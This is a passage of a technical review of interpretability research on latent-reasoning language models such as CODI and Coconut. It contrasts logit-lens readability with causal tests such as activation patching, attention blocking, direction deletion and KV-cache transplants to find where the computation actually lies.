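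On arithmetic, patching any one of CODI's first five thought positions recovers between 21% and 23%, but the logit lens reveals intermediate results almost only at the even-numbered thoughts. Patching therefore has nearly the same effect at positions whose outputs differ greatly in readability. However, patching a position at a low layer also replaces the input it received from the previous thought, so part of the effect at an unreadable position may come from replacing a readable input.

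The two tests give different results on the Llama version of Coconut. Removing its thoughts lowers its arithmetic score by 21 points, so its correct answers depend on something at those positions. Yet patching all its thoughts into the partner run restores almost none of the original output. The thoughts may supply only part of what the answer requires, with the rest coming from the question. Patching the later layers at the position just before the answer restores much of the original output.

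### A few directions carry most of the effect

A thought in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and the model may depend on only some of them. To find the important ones, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* calculates the gradient of the loss at each thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would alter the loss most. It then finds the smallest set of perpendicular directions that accounts for 95% of the total squared gradient across many problems.

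On ProsQA, this takes an average of 12 directions in Coconut and 33 in CODI. On arithmetic, it takes an average of 127 in Coconut and 36 in CODI. For arithmetic in CODI, the readable thoughts (0, 2 and 4) need 51 to 64 directions each, while the unreadable ones (1, 3 and 5) need 13 to 18. The readable thoughts thus affect the loss along more directions, but the unreadable ones still affect it.

If the columns of B are the chosen directions, the intervention replaces a thought h with

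h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

Setting α = 0 deletes the part of the thought that lies along these directions, and a large α amplifies it. On arithmetic, deleting it lowers accuracy in all four models, while deleting an equal number of random directions has almost no effect. Amplification is less specific, because amplifying random directions changes about as many answers as amplifying the chosen ones.

On ProsQA, deletion leaves accuracy intact, but strong amplification changes more answers in Coconut and the pause model than random directions do. The researchers conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree and that the categories "used" and "bypassed" are too crude. The deletion result bears more directly on normal operation, because amplification goes up to a factor of 100, far beyond anything the model produces by itself. The amplification result therefore shows only that a thought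 can affect the answer.

None of this shows what the directions mean. The directions could coincide with the unembedding directions of numbers, in which case the lens would read what the model uses, or they could be nearly perpendicular to them. Measuring the overlap between the two sets would help distinguish these possibilities.

### A state that stays readable after it has done its work

Liang and Pan's arithmetic task with modulus 50 lets us compare readability and causal effect at each position. In the earlier example with inputs 7, 12 and 9, the answer is 16 and the intermediate state, 35, is readable at all six thoughts.

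Suppose the second input is 13 instead of 12, so the intermediate state becomes 42 and the answer becomes 29. Patching a state from the original run into this altered run tests whether the 35 at that position restores the answer 16. Liang and Pan patched states this way on many problems.

They also used attention blocking, which sets the attention from one position to another to zero. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the start marker, all six thoughts and the end marker, accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then reopened one of these sources at a time.

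| Position | Accuracy recovered by patching | Effect of reopening only this source |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100% (after layer 2) | Does not restore most of the accuracy |
| Thought 1 | About 80% | Restores most of it |
| Thought 2 | About 70% (earlier layers) | Restores most of it |
| Thoughts 3 and 4 | 0% | Restores most of it |
| Thoughts 5 and 6 | 0% | Does not restore most of it |

Patching the start marker works completely, even though the start marker alone is not enough for the answer position. The model apparently computes the 35 at the marker and copies it to the thoughts, where the answer position reads it, so a patch at the marker corrects every later copy.

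The two tests give different results for thoughts 3 and 4, most likely because the model stores several copies of the state. When researchers patch thought 3 in the altered run, it holds 35, but thoughts 1 and 2 still hold 42 and can outweigh it. When thought 3 is the only source available in an unaltered run, there is no conflicting value. Thoughts 3 and 4 contain a usable copy of the state, even though patching them alone has no effect.

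Thoughts 5 and 6 fail both tests, but the state can still be decoded there. They are the clearest known case in a CODI model of a decodable state that the answer does not depend on. A researcher who decoded only those two positions would find the correct value, 35, and could wrongly conclude that the model was about to use it there.

The last input reaches the answer by a separate route. When Liang and Pan altered the 9 in such a problem instead of the 12, patching the thoughts recovered 0%, but patching the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%. This confirms that the final multiplication happens at the answer position, so reading the thoughts cannot capture it.

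### Transplanting the cache

*SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) transplants hidden states, which the lens reads, separately from cached keys and values to find out which of the two carries a calculation.

In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 in all. In a second problem, she also has 8 blue balls but is left with 11 red ones, so the answer is 19. The researchers run a GPT-2 CODI model on both problems. Partway through, they copy part of the second run into the first and check whether the model now prefers 19 to 13 and to two other candidate answers. They use similar problems about books and coins to test whether the wording matters.

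| Copied at the last latent step | New answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Current hidden state | 0% |
| Keys at the latent positions (balls only) | 0% |
| Values at the latent positions, layers 0 to 7 | 0.6% |
| Values at the latent positions, layers 8 to 9 | 88.7% |
| Values at the latent positions, layers 8 to 11 | 99.8% |
| Keys and values at the latent positions, all layers | 100% |

When the researchers copied the hidden state along with the values from layers 8 to 11, the rate was 99.6% to 100% for the three wordings. When they copied only the values and let the model answer freely, it wrote the new answer in 97.8% of cases, so the effect does not depend on the short list of candidates.

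The late-layer values are also necessary. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with those from a randomly chosen problem of the same type, the model kept its original answer in only 21.1% of cases. Making the same replacement in the keys, or in the lower-layer values, changed nothing.

Copying the current hidden state is least likely to show an effect at the last latent step, because hardly any latent computation remains that could use it. One step earlier, copying it alone produced the new answer in 24.6% of cases, and copying it together with the late-layer values produced the new answer in 100% of cases, up from 46.9% for those values alone. The vector that the lens reads therefore does affect the answer at that earlier step, but by the last step its influence has mostly passed into the cache.

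The cached values depend on earlier thoughts because each latent position takes the previous thought as its input. A number that is readable with the lens in one thought can end up in the next position's values, along with information that attention has copied from the question. The experiment shows where the information is stored when the model is about to answer, but it doesn't rule out that the thoughts helped produce it.

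No single position carries the result. Copying the cache at only the last latent position, together with the hidden state, succeeds in 20.3% of cases, while copying at least the last three positions succeeds in 98.4% or more. The effect is also spread over several attention heads. The most effective head alone achieves 2.3%, the best five achieve 82.4%, and the best eight achieve 96.8%. Eight random heads achieve 2.0%.

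The values do not seem to hold just the number 19, because values from other problems with that answer work in only 40% to 45% of cases. That is hardly better than the 35% to 47% for values from unrelated problems. (Even a disrupted model often picks the new answer because the candidate list is so short.) Ding and colleagues conclude that the values carry the whole calculation, tied to its context, rather than a reusable intermediate result.

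Their linear probes support this view. The probes easily recover the question's numbers from these values, but only partly recover the intermediate and final results. Shifting the values along a probe's direction changed the probe's output but did not make the intended new answer the model's top prediction. So a probe can find a direction that correlates with a result without finding the one the model uses.

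### Other sizes and other training runs

The same test locates the calculation elsewhere in larger models. Ding and colleagues further trained Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on these problems and examined only tasks that a model solved at least 80% of the time. In the 1-billion-parameter model, copying the cache at the latent positions always gave the new arithmetic answer, and copying the question's cache never did. In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying the question's cache always gave the new answer, and copying the cache at the latent positions never did.

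Two further tests on the larger model show that its latent thoughts contribute little to this task. The model already favors the correct answer before the latent phase in all 32 problems tested. It still does so in every problem after the latent positions' cache is set to zero, but setting the question's cache to zero reduces this to 41.7%. The model may finish the calculation while it reads the question, or it may go back to the question at the answer position, and these tests cannot distinguish between the two. The same pattern holds for tasks such as looking up which room a person's badge opens. All of these tasks are simple enough that an 8-billion-parameter model may not need extra steps.

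The GPT-2 result does not hold for every CODI model of the same size either. Ding and colleagues trained three new ones, which preferred the correct answer in 94% to 99% of problems. Copying the values from layers 8 and 9 succeeded in only 5% to 14% of cases. Copying the whole cache succeeded in 87% to 91%, but copying only the latent positions or only the question succeeded in at most 43%. In these models the calculation seems to depend on both parts together. The detailed account of the late-layer values therefore applies to one trained network rather than to CODI in general.

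### Decodability against causal effect

A state can be decodable or not, and it can affect the answer or not. All four combinations have some support, but the evidence varies in strength.

| | Affects the answer | Does not detectably affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | Liang and Pan's two-hop task: the lens shows the state at thoughts 1 and 2, and patching them recovers about 80% and 70% | The same task: the state is still readable at thoughts 5 and 6, but both patching and attention blocking find no substantial effect |
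| **Not decodable** | Partly filled: transplanted CODI thoughts often change the answer without showing the altered value as the top token, and cached values control the answer in one GPT-2 CODI model | Coconut on ProsQA: the printed lens readings show only the answer marker, and patching or removing the thoughts changes almost nothing |

The lower left cell matters most for judging a low score, but it has the weakest support. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, the source of the transplanted thoughts, checked only the top token. In the cache study, the values lie outside the vector that the lens normally reads, and the earlier thoughts that produced them may have been legible. A stronger example would be a thought that reliably changes the answer when transplanted, even though neither the top ten tokens nor a ranking of the plausible candidates shows the result.

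Whether the ProsQA thoughts belong in the lower right cell depends on how one reads them. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ranked only the problem's own categories in their fine-tuned Coconut model, the final answer ranked first. By that standard, the thoughts belong in the upper right cell, because they contain a readable answer that the model does not need.

### What a low top-k score leaves open

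When the expected token rarely appears among the top k, at least five explanations are possible, and more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The thought does not contain the state | Train a linear probe on the same vector, and transplant the vector into another problem | The probe stays at chance and the transplant has no effect |
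| The thought contains the state along other directions | Compare the probe with a lens restricted to the candidates, then change the thought along the probe's direction | The probe succeeds where the lens fails, and the answer follows the change |
| The state is in another layer or in the cache | Decode every layer, and transplant the cached keys and values while leaving the current vector alone | The state appears lower in the network, or the answer follows the cache |
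| No vocabulary token stands for what the model stores | Swap thoughts between problems that differ in the exact state but agree in the proposed substitute | The answer stays correct after the swap |
| The work takes place at the question or the answer | Ask for the answer before the latent phase, remove the thoughts, and patch the question and answer positions | Accuracy survives without thoughts, and patching elsewhere changes the answer |

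The first explanation is the hardest to establish. A linear probe can miss a nonlinear code, and a transplant can fail because other positions hold copies that outweigh the new state, as probably happened at thoughts 3 and 4 in Liang and Pan's task. Transplanting all the thoughts together can reduce the second risk.

The same task gives the simplest example of the swap test for missing tokens. If the last input is 10, the states 7 and 12 both lead to the answer 21, because 7 × 10 + 1 = 71 and 12 × 10 + 1 = 121 both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. A model that stores only a state's group should still answer 21 after researchers swap the thoughts of two such problems. To rule out that the thoughts have no effect, they would also have to swap in a state from another group, such as 8, and check that the answer changes to 31.
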